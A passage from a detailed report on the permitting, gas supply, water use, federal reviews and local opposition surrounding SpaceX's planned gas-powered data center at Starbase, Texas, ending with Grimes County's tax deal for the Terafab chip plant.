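TCEQ will decide first, and the EPA or a court could later disagree. The agency had not responded to TechCrunch's questions when the article appeared.

If regulators treat the turbines and fuel cells as one project, SpaceX will need a major-source permit before it can build the fuel cells. The turbines' approval would also be open to challenge, because a standard permit cannot authorize part of a new major source. SpaceX could try to bring combined emissions under the threshold by accepting lower limits. For NOx, that would mean cutting about 56 tons, perhaps by running the turbines less once the fuel cells were working. Carbon monoxide would be harder, since the fuel cells alone would emit 245 tons and the threshold is 250. SpaceX would have to install fewer fuel cells or clean their exhaust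 further.

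## Gas, grid connection, water and federal approvals

An air permit allows SpaceX to burn gas at the site, but the company still has to get the gas there. It also needs cooling water, somewhere to send its wastewater and possibly federal permits, depending on what is on the land. Starbase's status as a city makes little difference to most of these needs, with water the main exception.

### The Starpipe pipeline

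SpaceX is building Starpipe, an 8-mile gas pipeline that it planned as a rocket fuel project. Starship burns liquid methane, the main component of natural gas. Each launch uses about 630,000 gallons, which hundreds of tanker trucks deliver, according to BIC Magazine. The pipeline would instead carry gas to a planned plant at Starbase that would chill it into a liquid. SpaceX intended to start construction in July 2026 and have the line in service by late January 2027, according to Reuters' *SpaceX plans to build ‘Starpipe’ natural gas pipeline to fuel Starship rockets* (2026).

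The owner, SpaceX subsidiary Lone Star Mineral Development, filed its plans with the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil, gas and pipelines within the state. Bloomberg's *Musk Wins SpaceX Starbase Land Dispute in Texas Regulator Vote* reports that the commissioners had earlier voted 3–0 to make the subsidiary the operator of inactive wells on 24 acres at the launch complex, over the objections of a company that claimed the land.

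The Railroad Commission regulates pipelines both inside and outside cities, and a 2015 state law stops cities from regulating most oil and gas operations. Starbase therefore mainly has a say over how a pipeline crosses its streets.

Starpipe would begin on 83 acres at the Port of Brownsville that SpaceX was negotiating to lease for 50 years, BIC Magazine reports. When SpaceX filed the plans, "Starbase" meant the area around the launch pad, because the data center site was still in Brownsville. The site is about 13 miles west of the pad, so Starpipe, an 8-mile line ending near the pad, would start a few miles east of the site. SpaceX would need a connecting line to supply the data center from Starpipe, or it could take gas from another pipeline near the port.

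### How much gas the project would burn

SpaceX has not published Starpipe's capacity, but the pipe's diameter of 16 inches allows a rough estimate. Live in the Future, a technology website, suggests the Weymouth equation, a formula that pipeline engineers have used since 1912:

Flow = 433.5 × (T₀ ÷ P₀) × D^(8/3) × √[(P₁² − P₂²) ÷ (G × T × L × Z)]

D is the inside diameter in inches, L the length in miles, and P₁ and P₂ the pressures at the two ends. The other terms describe the gas and the standard conditions for measuring it. With an inside diameter of 15.25 inches and typical values for the gas, the result depends mostly on pressure:

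- **From 800 down to 500 pounds per square inch:** about 285 million cubic feet a day.
- **From 1,000 down to 600 pounds per square inch:** about 365 million cubic feet a day.

At their full output of 748 megawatts, the turbines would burn about 180 million cubic feet of gas a day to generate about 18 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. A cubic foot of gas contains about 0.304 kilowatt-hours of heat. Mobile turbines like SpaceX's turn roughly 33 percent of that heat into electricity, or about 0.1 kilowatt-hours per cubic foot.

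Fuel cells are more efficient. At 50 percent efficiency, they would generate about 0.152 kilowatt-hours from each cubic foot of gas. Running 4.3 gigawatts of them for a day would produce 103 million kilowatt-hours and use about 680 million cubic feet.

| Use | Gas per day, million cubic feet | Share of Starpipe's estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Starship launches a year | 3.6 | About 1% |
| 35 turbines at full output | 180 | 49–63% |
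| 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells | 680 | 186–239% |
| Turbines and fuel cells together | 860 | 236–302% |

PwC's *Adapting domestic gas infrastructure to meet AI's energy demand* gives a similar result. It puts the gas needed for one gigawatt at 83 Olympic swimming pools an hour, or about 176 million cubic feet a day. At that rate, SpaceX's turbines would use about 130 million cubic feet a day and the fuel cells about 760 million. The turbine figure is lower than the previous estimate because PwC's number implies plants that are about 45 percent efficient, and mobile turbines are less efficient than that.

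Starpipe could therefore supply more than enough gas for the turbines, but not enough for the fuel cells. Its capacity is also far more than SpaceX needs for the 25 launches a year that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) currently allows. Using all of it for rocket fuel would take roughly 2,000 to 2,500 launches a year. Sergio Chapa, a gas analyst whom Hiar and Webb quote, concluded that SpaceX was planning either many more launches or some other use for gas at Starbase. Musk has talked about thousands of launches a year, so the pipe's size does not prove that SpaceX was planning a power plant.

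### Where the rest of the gas could come from

No public document names a gas supplier for the project. Stan Lindsey, an oil and gas consultant, told Reuters that Starpipe could connect to an expansion of Enbridge's Valley Crossing Pipeline, which would run close to Starpipe's starting point. The existing Valley Crossing line can carry about 2.6 billion cubic feet a day, mostly for customers in Mexico. The fuel cells alone would use about a quarter of that.

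SpaceX would also have to compete with the gas export terminals planned at the port. In LDC Gas Forums' *US data centers face growing pains in securing natural gas pipeline capacity* (2025), Jack Weixel of the research firm East Daley Analytics warned that buyers had already claimed much of the gas production that would meet new demand. Pipeline companies also want long-term contracts before they build. One industry speaker's answer to a data center developer who asked for 5 gigawatts at once would be, "I'm probably not going to talk to you for very long." SpaceX has applied for almost exactly that much, but it could build in stages and has more money to back a contract than most developers.

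SpaceX is preparing to buy gas itself, and possibly to produce it. Hast (2026), in *SpaceX is hiring in natural gas trading for energy needs*, reports that the company was looking for someone to build a trading team. SpaceX has also signed more than 100 oil and gas leases with Texas landowners since 2023. Drilling is a much less certain source of gas than buying, because the company has no drilling experience and may not find enough.

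### Why SpaceX would generate its own power

Waiting for a grid connection could delay the data center by years. The grid operator, ERCOT, used to study large new users one at a time but now studies them in groups. The deadline to qualify for the first group, Batch Zero, was in July 2026. Hiar and Webb report that its members will learn in the spring how much power they can have, and that they will receive all the grid's spare capacity until 2032. Later applicants will probably have to wait for new power plants and transmission lines.

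There is no public sign that SpaceX entered this project in Batch Zero. Doing so would have been difficult because the company did not ask Brownsville to release the land until August.

SpaceX also plans to supply its own power for a chip factory in Grimes County, using gas plants and large batteries. "We're bringing our own power," Riley Trettel, who oversees the company's energy and data center development, told a public meeting about the factory, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX and Tesla plan their own natural gas power plants* (2026). Many other developers are doing the same. Texas has more than 80 gigawatts of new gas plants in development, and about half of that capacity would serve only data centers, The Texas Tribune reports. *The Great Power Secession* (Hester, 2026) describes one developer with state permission for 7.65 gigawatts of gas generation on a single ranch in West Texas.

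A plant without a grid connection has no outside backup. SpaceX would need spare turbines, fuel cells or batteries to keep its computers running when equipment failed, so it could not use all of the capacity listed in its air permit applications at once.

### Which electricity rules apply off the grid

Senate Bill 6, Texas's main law for large electricity users, would mostly not apply to the project while it stayed off the grid. The 2025 law generally covers users that ask to connect 75 megawatts or more to ERCOT's grid. They must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the land, and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas. Those that connect after 2025 must also let grid operators cut their power in an emergency.

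These rules would apply to SpaceX only if it later asked for a grid connection, which it might want for backup or to sell surplus electricity.

State law also generally exempts a company from regulation as an electric utility if it supplies power only to itself. SpaceX plans to own both the power plant and the data center, which fits the exemption. It rents computing capacity to Google, Anthropic and other companies, according to InternetUA's *SpaceX планує збудувати газову електростанцію та дата-центр у Техасі за $24 млрд* (2026). Renting out computing capacity is not selling electricity, but the exemption would be less certain if another company owned the data center and bought power from SpaceX.

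None of this depends on the site being in Starbase. ERCOT does not give projects priority in its queue based on their city, and an off-grid plant in Brownsville would have avoided the same rules.

### Who would supply the water

The most likely water supplier is the Brownsville Public Utilities Board, the city-owned water and power utility, which already serves SpaceX's operations near the coast. Trucks used to carry drinking water there under a contract capped at 60,000 gallons a day, according to bdtechtube's *SpaceX is building a water pipeline to Starbase* (2025). The article describes a pipeline that would replace the trucks. The pipeline probably follows Highway 4, the only road to the launch area, which would take it past the data center site.

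SpaceX's projects in the area now use about 2 million gallons of water a day, nearly a tenth as much as all of Brownsville. The company is not guaranteed more, despite pledging up to $220 million for the city's water projects.

The new supply will also take time. Under the city's plan, the first expansion of the desalination plant would raise production from 7.5 million to 10 million gallons a day, FOX 26 Houston reports. Producing 20 million gallons a day is a long-term goal.

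SpaceX said it wanted the site moved to get services faster, but Starbase ran no public utilities in August 2025, according to Gadget Review's *SpaceX builds water pipeline to Starbase with unusual access terms*. SpaceX managed the water system itself and could choose whom to supply because it did not have a certificate of convenience and necessity, the state document that gives a utility the right and duty to serve an area. That was a problem for the owners of nearly 40 properties between Brownsville and the coast, who had lost their county water deliveries that July.

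Bringing the site into Starbase's city limits did not automatically change who may supply its water, because the Public Utility Commission of Texas sets the boundaries of certified water areas separately. It is unclear who holds the certificate for the site. If a Brownsville utility does, it can keep serving the land, and Starbase could not simply take over.

### How much water the project would need

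Like many data center operators in Texas, SpaceX has not published a figure for its site's water use. Martin (2026) reports in *Data Center Water Use in Texas Impossible to Quantify* that state planners want the numbers but operators worry about confidentiality.

The data center's water use depends mostly on how it is cooled. Most new AI data centers pump liquid past the chips in a closed loop, which needs little new water after the first fill. The loop then has to release its heat outdoors. Evaporating water to do this uses a great deal of it. Fans and radiators use almost no water but need more electricity than evaporation, especially in a place as hot as Brownsville.

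The University of Houston's *Thirsty Data* estimates water use for a gas-powered, 1.2-gigawatt data center in Abilene, Texas, with closed-loop cooling at the chips. The table scales those estimates to SpaceX's generating capacity.

| Outdoor cooling | Abilene, billion gallons a year | 748 megawatts, million gallons a day | 5 gigawatts, million gallons a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled chillers | 4.9–7.6 | 8–13 | 57–88 |
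| Hybrid of water and air | 0.6–1.3 | 1–2 | 7–15 |

These figures are probably high for SpaceX, because some of its generating capacity would be spare. The Abilene estimates may be high too. The Texas Observer cites a projection of about 25 billion gallons a year for all existing data centers in Texas, and by those estimates water-cooled chillers at Abilene alone would use at least a fifth of that.

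By the table's figures, a 5-gigawatt data center with water-cooled chillers would need several times the 18 million gallons a day that SpaceX's money would add to Brownsville's supply. SpaceX would therefore have to cool most of the data center with air or find another water source, such as treated wastewater or seawater.

The power plant should need much less water. The turbines in SpaceX's filing do not make steam, so they do not need large cooling towers, although some turbines use water to reduce pollution or cool the incoming air. Fuel cells also need little water after they start. Oracle says in *The facts about Project Jupiter water usage* (2026) that its fuel cells and cooling system in New Mexico would need an initial fill and then a low volume of water. Oracle is defending its own project, but the claim is consistent with how the technology works.

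Because the site is within Starbase's city limits, Starbase's commissioners, not Brownsville's, now decide whether to require closed-loop cooling there. That requirement alone would not have limited water use, as the Abilene estimates show. Brownsville may be able to limit use more effectively through its utility, which could write a daily limit into any new water contract with SpaceX.

### Who would treat the wastewater

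SpaceX has not said where the site's wastewater would go. Besides workers' sewage, the site could produce salty water from its cooling system, because evaporation leaves behind minerals that operators have to flush out.

The company could send this water to Brownsville's sewers if the utility agreed and the water met the utility's standards. It could also build its own treatment plant, but it would need a TCEQ permit to discharge the treated water into a stream or the ship channel. The process for that permit is much more public than the one for the turbines. For one industrial wastewater application in Cameron County, TCEQ put the draft permit in the Port Isabel library and allowed affected people to request a contested case hearing.

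SpaceX also needs state permission for rainwater runoff from the construction site, as do all builders who disturb an acre or more of land. Builders normally get it quickly by registering for a general permit. Starbase cannot waive either requirement.

### When federal law would require a review

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, such as issuing certain permits, providing money or allowing the use of federal land. If SpaceX builds on private land with its own money, the project may not need any such decision, and so may not need a review under the act.

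Wetlands are the most likely reason the project would need federal approval. A company needs a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers before it puts soil or other fill into federally protected waters, including some wetlands. Since a 2023 Supreme Court decision, federal protection generally covers only wetlands with a continuous surface connection to a river, lake, sea or similar water. The site extends to the edge of the port, so it could contain such wetlands, but a surveyor would have to check.

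Commercial projects that destroy no more than half an acre of protected wetland can often use a nationwide permit, which the Army Corps of Engineers has written in advance. Larger losses normally require an individual permit, with a public notice and a study of alternatives. SpaceX wants to move rockets by barge, and it would also need the Corps' permission to build a dock in the ship channel.

If the Corps or another federal agency has to issue a permit for the project, it must first consult the US Fish and Wildlife Service about any protected species that its decision may affect. Even if the project needs no such permit, SpaceX may not kill or harm endangered animals, including by destroying habitat in a way that injures them. Ocelots and aplomado falcons, both endangered, live in Cameron County. If construction is likely to harm them, SpaceX could apply for a permit that allows limited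 harm in return for a conservation plan.

The third trigger is federal land. The site is private, but the Lower Rio Grande Valley National Wildlife Refuge owns scattered tracts between Brownsville and the coast. A gas or water line across one of them would need the refuge's permission, and that decision would require a review.

There is no known federal filing for the data center or its power plant. The one known Army Corps of Engineers filing in the area is for a different project, the methane plant near the launch pad, whose plans the Corps published in a notice in August 2025. The lack of a filing does not show whether the site has protected wetlands, because landowners often make the first assessment themselves and small amounts of fill may not require a public notice.

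### Why the launch reviews do not cover the data center

The FAA's environmental reviews at Starbase are about rockets because SpaceX needs the agency's license to launch them. In June 2022, the FAA cleared SpaceX's launch plans on condition that the company resolve more than 75 issues, according to Texas Public Radio's *Cameron County gives roads official support to SpaceX* (2022). SpaceX does not need an FAA license to run computers or gas turbines, and the 2022 clearance does not authorize either at the new site.

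The FAA once considered a SpaceX power plant as part of a launch-site review. Wccftech's *As SpaceX gears up to build natural gas related infrastructure* describes the earlier plan, which included a 250-megawatt gas plant, a desalination plant and a pipeline. The FAA reviewed them because they would have supported launches, but SpaceX dropped the power and desalination plants before the review ended. The new power plant would have three times the capacity of the earlier one, even without the fuel cells, but the FAA has no comparable reason to review it because it would serve a data center 13 miles from the launch site.

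## How residents and neighbors can object

Anyone may speak at Starbase's hearing on 9 December, but only city residents, most of whom have ties to SpaceX, can vote its commissioners out. Everyone else has to rely on the courts, TCEQ and the officials they elect elsewhere. Local groups have tried most of these routes against SpaceX's rocket business since 2021 and have seldom won.

### Who has something at stake

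| Group | Votes in Starbase? | Could gain | Could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starbase residents who work for SpaceX or live in its housing | Yes | Jobs and a growing employer | City services, if the project pays no city tax |
| Other Starbase residents and landowners | Only those who live there | City services, higher land values | Freedom to use their land as they like, and money, if they pay city tax and SpaceX does not |
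| People in Brownsville and the port area | No | Jobs, water projects | Clean air, quiet, water |
| Beach users and Indigenous groups | Very few | Little | Easy access to the coast, undeveloped land |

Most of Starbase's residents are SpaceX employees, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). If they opposed the data center, they would be opposing their employer and, in many cases, their landlord. The employees live mainly near the launch pad, about 12 miles east of the site, so they are unlikely to hear the turbines. None appears to have commented publicly on the data center.

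Landowners without ties to SpaceX have complained publicly about Starbase's zoning and its September annexation, but apparently not about this project. Those who live elsewhere owe the city property tax but cannot vote there.

Opinion in Brownsville is divided. Members of the public spoke on both sides when the city released the land in August. Environmental advocates protested outside the county courthouse on 10 November, according to KRGV's *Advocates urge Cameron County leaders to reject $24B SpaceX data center* (2026). The county refused SpaceX a tax break a week later. Rebekah (Bekah) Hinojosa, a leading opponent, co-founded the South Texas Environmental Justice Network. The Border Chronicle's *Up Against Giants* reports that she lives in Brownsville, 20 miles from the launch complex, and that exploding rockets have rattled her windows.

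The network includes leaders of the Carrizo/Comecrudo Nation of Texas, whose members call themselves the Esto'k Gna. The federal government does not recognize the tribe, which says its ancestors lived and were buried around Boca Chica for thousands of years, Courthouse News reports. Members pray and bathe where the Rio Grande meets the Gulf, the setting of their creation story. The only road to the beach runs past the data center site, and thousands of construction workers may use it, though the data center would not close the beach.

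News coverage does not give the distance from the site to the nearest home. The closest houses are probably on the eastern edge of Brownsville or along Highway 4. Residents can measure the distance to their homes from the coordinates in SpaceX's air filing, 25.957265 north and 97.369633 west, which The 956 Report published. The distance matters because Brownsville's draft rules would have kept data centers at least a mile from neighborhoods. Brownsville's wind blows mostly from the southeast, so it would usually carry the exhaust inland, away from the houses near the launch pad.

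### Speaking at the hearing and requesting records

Texas law requires a city to let the public speak about an agenda item before or while its governing body considers it. Starbase may limit each person's time, but it may not forbid criticism or admit only residents. The commissioners do not have to answer questions or change their minds.

Speakers could still influence the terms by asking for limits on noise and water use, or for a clause making SpaceX repay tax if it creates fewer jobs than it promised. They could also ask the clerk to confirm that Bobby Peden and Jordan Buss, the two commissioners who work for SpaceX, have filed conflict-of-interest affidavits.

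Two members of the commission make a quorum, so Peden and Buss could violate the Texas Open Meetings Act by discussing the tax break privately at work. The commissioners may negotiate economic incentives in a closed session, but they must announce the session and take the final vote in public. Any interested person can sue over a violation, and a court can cancel a decision that resulted from one. There is no evidence that Peden and Buss have broken this law.

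The Texas Public Information Act lets anyone request government records without giving a reason. A city that cannot release them promptly has ten business days to say when it will, or to ask the state attorney general for permission to withhold them. If someone sends Starbase a request on Monday, 7 December, that period ends on 21 December, well after the vote. The records could still support a later lawsuit. The act covers governments, so SpaceX does not have to release its files.

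Objectors can request records from several governments at once. Civil rights lawyers did this after police arrested a local activist, asking Brownsville's city hall for its communications with SpaceX about the case, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Activists Resist Elon Musk's SpaceX "Colonization" of South Texas*. For the data center, TCEQ should have the air permit applications, and Brownsville should have its correspondence with SpaceX about the land.

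### Voting

The earliest regular election for a Starbase commissioner is probably in May 2027. Residents cannot force an earlier one, because general-law cities like Starbase have no recall elections. They also cannot petition for a public vote to overturn the tax break, though some city charters let voters do this for certain decisions.

Brownsville's voters can still vote out the officials who gave up the land. Mayor John Cowen Jr. won a four-year term in 2023, so his office should be on the ballot in May 2027. A new mayor could negotiate harder over water but could not take the site back from Starbase.

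### Comments and hearings at TCEQ

For the turbines, three ways to object were closed from the start because SpaceX used a standard permit:

- a formal comment period on the plant
- a public meeting with TCEQ staff
- a contested case hearing

All three would be available for the fuel cells if SpaceX needed a case-by-case permit for them. But only an "affected person", someone with a personal legal or economic interest that the general public does not share, can get a contested case hearing. That person must also have already raised the issue in a comment. In air cases, TCEQ staff have generally treated people who live more than a mile from a plant as no more affected than everyone else. If TCEQ applied that approach here, nearly all Brownsville residents would be ineligible for a hearing.

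A group can request a hearing if at least one member is affected, the issue fits the group's purpose, and members do not have to take part in the case individually. An organization with a member who lives beside the site might therefore be the most effective objector to the fuel cells.

Residents and neighbors still have some options under a standard permit. Anyone can report a suspected violation to TCEQ, as environmental groups did in November over early construction. The turbines will also need a federal operating permit, which normally comes with a public comment period. People who comment can later ask the EPA to object to the permit, but the turbines will probably have been running for months by then.

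Neighbors may have a better opportunity to object if SpaceX wants to discharge treated wastewater from the site, which would probably require an individual permit. *Executive Director's Backup Documents Filed for Consideration of Hearing Requests* (Malley, 2025) describes the process. The company publishes two notices, and anyone may comment or ask for a public meeting. TCEQ must respond to every significant comment, and people then have 30 days to request a contested case hearing.

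### The launch-pad wastewater permit

SpaceX's launch pad went through that process in 2024 and 2025, and opponents did not get a contested case hearing. The dispute was about the deluge system, which sprays large amounts of water under a rocket during launch to absorb heat and noise. Some of the water runs into tidal wetlands that drain to the Rio Grande.

SpaceX had been using the system since July 2023 but did not apply for the state permit until 1 July 2024, according to the South Texas Environmental Justice Network's hearing request (2024). *Texas cancels water permit hearing for Musk's SpaceX launch site* (Willson, 2024) reports that the EPA found the company had been releasing wastewater without a permit. TCEQ staff finished their technical review by 5 September, although SpaceX had submitted only two of the four rounds of water samples that the application form called for. The draft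 permit required the company to supply the rest later.

In November 2024 TCEQ canceled a public hearing on the permit. That month it also allowed SpaceX to keep discharging for 300 days or until it had a permit, according to The Texas Tribune's *South Texas groups sue TCEQ* (2024). The network, the Carrizo/Comecrudo Nation and the local environmental group Save RGV sued the agency over that decision in December.

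On 26 December the network requested a contested case hearing. It argued that the launch site could release 358,000 gallons of untreated industrial wastewater after a single launch, and it described how five members used the land and water nearby. Hinojosa had moved to Brownsville to be closer to the beach and led tours there several times a year. Juan Mancias, a tribal elder, bathed in the river mouth as a religious practice and feared the discharges would pollute it. Another member, Josette Hinojosa, said beach closures had forced her to turn back from tribal ceremonies several times.

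Three associations and 12 individuals asked for hearings, and SpaceX opposed the requests. But TCEQ's Office of Public Interest Counsel, which represents the public interest within the agency, sided with the three associations. Its *Response to Requests for Hearing* recommended a 180-day hearing on eight issues.

TCEQ's commissioners took up the case on 13 February 2025, refused all the requests and issued the permit. Behind the Black, a space blog sympathetic to SpaceX, quotes the chair, Brooke Paup, as saying that the groups had identified no new facts or errors that would change the staff's decision. She said they also hadn't shown that the discharges would affect their worship or recreation "in a manner different than the general public".

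Her second reason is hard to reconcile with the evidence. Most people do not bathe in the river mouth as a religious duty, and the commission's own public interest lawyers thought the groups met the test. But none of the five members said they lived beside the launch pad, and visitors to a public place have a harder time showing a special injury than next-door homeowners do. A neighbor of the data center would have a better case than the beachgoers did, but could make it only if SpaceX needed a permit that allowed a hearing.

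### Going to court

The right to sue depends on what the objector wants to challenge.

State law generally gives an affected person 30 days to challenge TCEQ's decision on the turbine permit in a Travis County court, so the deadline should be around 16 December. The federal Clean Air Act also allows citizens to sue a company that builds a major pollution source without the required permit. Opponents could argue that the turbines and the fuel cells are one major source. To have standing in federal court, they would have to show that the pollution harms or threatens them personally, and a group could rely on a member who breathes the air nearby.

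People who pay property tax to Starbase may be able to sue to stop the city from spending money illegally, even if they live elsewhere. This rule applies more clearly to a cash grant under the Chapter 380 agreement than to the tax abatement, because waiving a tax may not count as spending. Brownsville residents would have no standing as taxpayers unless they also owned property in Starbase.

Once the plant is running, people who own or rent homes nearby could sue SpaceX for nuisance if noise or fumes substantially interfered with their use of the property. A permit from TCEQ would not automatically defeat such a claim.

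Most earlier lawsuits over SpaceX's operations at Boca Chica have failed or ended without a ruling on the main question:

| Filed | What the plaintiffs challenged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Beach closures for launches | Texas Supreme Court upheld dismissal in June 2026 |
| April 2024 | State park land swap | SpaceX withdrew from the swap that November |
| October 2024 | Launch-pad discharges without a federal permit | Save RGV dropped the suit in February 2025 |
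| December 2024 | TCEQ's 300-day permission to discharge | Outcome unclear |
| June 2026 | Exchange of federal wildlife refuge land | No ruling reported |

Save RGV dropped its federal suit within days of TCEQ issuing the state permit, which had probably weakened the group's case. The group gave no sign of a settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Escapes Suit Over Wastewater Permit at Texas Launch Site* (2025).

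### Highway 4 and the beach

The longest fight has been over public access to Boca Chica Beach. Highway 4 is the only road to the beach, and a 2013 state law allows the county to close the beach and its access points for launches. Save RGV said in its lawsuit that the closures totaled up to 450 hours a year, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog.

In 2009, 77 percent of Texas voters approved a constitutional amendment guaranteeing "unrestricted" use of public beaches. Save RGV, the Sierra Club and the Carrizo/Comecrudo Nation argued that beach closures violated it. On 19 June 2026, the Texas Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the groups could not bring the case. In *Texas General Land Office v. SaveRGV*, Justice Rebeca Huddle (2026) relied on the amendment's statement that it "does not create a private right of enforcement". Only public officials can enforce the amendment. The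 court did not decide whether the closures were constitutional.

The officials who could enforce the amendment opposed the groups in the lawsuit. The county and the state land office were defendants, and the attorney general had joined the case to defend the 2013 law. Marisa Perales, the groups' lawyer, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the ruling made the amendment "toothless". Attorney General Ken Paxton replied that the closures kept Texans safe and were exactly what the launch site needed.

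Huddle left two narrower routes open. The tribe can bring a separate claim that the closures interfere with its religious practices, and landowners whose property rights are affected can sue under an older beach law. One Save RGV member had owned a house near the beach, but she never brought such a claim and eventually sold the house and moved away.

Starbase has gained influence over the beach since it became a city. In September 2025 it reached an agreement with Cameron County, described in The Texas Tribune's *Starbase will take partial control of beach* (2025). One opponent told the newspaper that the county should keep jurisdiction over the beach because Starbase was "clearly Elon Musk's company town". County Judge Eddie Treviño Jr. presented the agreement as a restoration partnership and said in a county statement that the beach must remain open unless SpaceX was testing or launching.

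### The land deals

In March 2024 the state parks commission agreed to give SpaceX 43 acres of Boca Chica State Park in exchange for 477 acres elsewhere in the county. People had sent more than 2,300 letters about the proposal, Fortune (2024) reports. Activists sued the next month, and in November SpaceX abandoned the swap, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Scraps Texas Land Swap Deal for Starship Rocket Hub* (2024). It is unclear how much the lawsuit influenced that decision.

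In a later, larger exchange with the US Fish and Wildlife Service, SpaceX would receive about 700 acres of national wildlife refuge and give up 683 acres of private land. According to FOX 4's *Texas Supreme Court sides with SpaceX over public beach access* (2026), the agency reasoned that it would trade land affected by SpaceX's operations for better habitat. In *Rio Grande Valley Groups Protest Musk's SpaceX Land Grab* (2026), Bekah Hinojosa called the plan part of a "rapid colonization" of Boca Chica. Her network and three other groups filed the federal suit in June.

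In November 2026, a possible new deal between Texas and SpaceX raised fears that the state would hand over control of the park. Starbase responded that Boca Chica beach was not being purchased, according to *Starbase says Boca Chica beach not part of potential land deal* (Garcia, 2026).

That assurance leaves most of the question open. The city could have said the same about the 2024 swap, because none of the 43 acres had beach access. Starbase does not own the park, so it cannot decide what the state will sell. A map of the proposed land would show whether the deal includes dunes or trails behind the beach. The coverage does not connect the deal to the data center site, which is private land 13 miles away.

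### The benefits supporters cite

The main economic figures come from SpaceX or from county officials who have supported its growth:

| Claimed benefit | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent jobs at the data center | About 500 | SpaceX's application to the county, in Marigny |
| Construction jobs, whole project | About 5,550 | Estimate in Marigny |
| Construction jobs so far | More than 3,000 | SpaceX's website, in Giella |
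| Money for Brownsville's water and wastewater systems | $200 million | SpaceX's website, in Giella |
| Local economic activity from all SpaceX operations, 2024–26 | More than $13 billion | County officials, in a January 2026 Texas Tribune story on Starbase's tax refund applications |
| Jobs supported by all SpaceX operations | More than 24,000 | County officials, in the same January 2026 story |

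The last two figures are mostly about rockets, so they are weak evidence of a data center's effects. A finished data center needs few workers, unlike a rocket factory, which needs thousands. In a county of more than 420,000 people, 500 permanent jobs would help but not change the economy much. Construction employs many more people, though only temporarily, and SpaceX has not said how many of them are local.

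SpaceX also says its data centers will expand local tax bases and bring "substantial new revenue for schools and public services", Giella reports. The claim is stronger for schools, because school districts cannot grant the kind of tax abatement Starbase is considering. Revenue for other public services depends on how much tax SpaceX persuades local governments to waive.

### Whether the neighbors are represented

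Critics can fairly object that the people who would breathe most of the exhaust cannot vote for the commissioners who control the site. Starbase had about 250 registered voters in the autumn of 2025, while Brownsville has nearly 200,000 residents. The commissioners could approve a noisy plant with generous tax terms and face no political consequences for upsetting people in Brownsville.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the state, not Starbase, regulates air pollution, and that the county sets its own taxes. Brownsville's residents vote for the county's leaders and for the governor, who appoints TCEQ's commissioners. The county's refusal of a tax break shows that this representation can matter. City limits always leave some neighbors without a vote, even when a factory at the edge of town can send smoke their way.

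Residents have more influence through their officials over taxes than over pollution. County commissioners can protect the county's revenue, but they cannot zone the site or set building conditions there. TCEQ can limit the exhaust, but it approved the turbines without formally consulting the neighbors. Its commissioners also answer to a governor elected statewide, and Cameron County has little more than 1 percent of the state's population. No local official whom Brownsville residents help elect can now require SpaceX to build farther from homes or install quieter equipment.

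Brownsville's elected commissioners could do that until 29 August. The strongest argument against the critics is that the commissioners gave up the power unanimously, in public and in exchange for water money. But SpaceX had not told the public what it would build, so the vote is poor evidence that the city accepted a power plant and data center next door.

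## The same approvals in ordinary cities and counties

Brownsville's commissioners did not work for SpaceX, but they released the site about ten days after the company asked. Other governments that SpaceX doesn't control have also given it much of what it wanted, sometimes just as quickly. Elsewhere, officials and voters have tried to keep data centers out, with mixed results.

### Grimes County and the Terafab chip plant

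On 3 June 2026 Grimes County, a rural county of about 34,000 people northwest of Houston, agreed to exempt a SpaceX chip plant from all county property tax. SpaceX plans to build the plant, called Terafab, with Musk's car company, Tesla, near a closed coal power station at the Gibbons Creek Reservoir. The early phases would cost about $55 billion, more than twice the cost of the first phase at Starbase, and the total could reach $119 billion, according to Tolomia (2026), in *SpaceX wins a Texas county tax break*.

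Dang and Sriram (2026) report in *SpaceX wins Texas county tax incentives for Terafab chip project* that more than 100 residents came to the hearing. They filled every seat and spilled into the corridors. The meeting lasted nearly four hours, and members of the public spoke for about half of it, according to KEDT's *Grimes County leaders approve tax break for planned SpaceX chip facility*. Most of the speakers were critical.

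Speakers feared for the county's water, power, wildlife and rural character. Heather Buchanan, a retiree whose land borders the reinvestment zone, worried that property values would either fall, making her home worth less, or rise, increasing her taxes. Susan Scott Watts asked for an independent environmental review and a public vote. Another resident predicted that the "vast majority" would vote the plan down, according to ABC13 Houston's *Grimes County grants tax break to SpaceX for proposed facility* (2026).

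Robert Irving, a local business owner, supported the plant but wanted SpaceX's commitments in writing. John Federspiel, who leads the project for SpaceX, told the court that the plant would use water from the reservoir instead of the county's groundwater and have its own fire and medical crews. Tolomia reports that this was the first county meeting SpaceX had attended in person since it announced Terafab.

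The commissioners court then created the reinvestment zone and approved the tax agreement, each by a 4–1 vote. None of its five members is reported to work for SpaceX. David Tullos, who cast the dissenting votes, called the process "hurried" and said it had felt more like a capitulation than a negotiation. Mayor John Cowen Jr. of Brownsville made a similar complaint that August. In both places SpaceX had bargaining power without holding a seat on the governing body, because it could credibly threaten to invest elsewhere.

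### What Grimes County gets in return

SpaceX will pay the county fixed amounts instead of property tax. The first payment, $10 million, is due 60 days after signing, followed by $20 million a year for 35 years, or $710 million in all. The company must also invest at least $5 billion and create at least 1,800 jobs. Like Cameron County's 20-year deal for Saronic, this one runs longer than Chapter 312 allows, and a different law presumably authorizes the extra years in both.

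The payments are large for Grimes County, which had budgeted for just over $38 million in total revenue in fiscal year 2026. Musk wrote on X that they would raise the county's tax revenue by about 25 percent. But $20 million is more than half of the county's budgeted revenue, so he may also have been counting the taxes of schools and other local bodies.

Tullos objected that the payments would not rise with inflation. If prices went up by 2.5 percent a year, the last $20 million payment would buy what $8.4 million buys today, and the 35 annual payments, which total $700 million, would be worth about $463 million in today's money.

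Whether the county got a good price depends mostly on how much SpaceX builds. At Starbase, the company expects $24 billion of spending to produce $13.8 billion of taxable value in the first year, or about 57 percent. Applying the same share to Terafab gives a rough idea of the tax rate that would raise $20 million:

| SpaceX's spending in Grimes County | Estimated taxable value | Rate per $100 that would raise $20 million |
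|---|---|---|
| $5 billion, the required minimum | $2.9 billion | $0.70 |
| $55 billion, the early phases | $31.6 billion | $0.06 |
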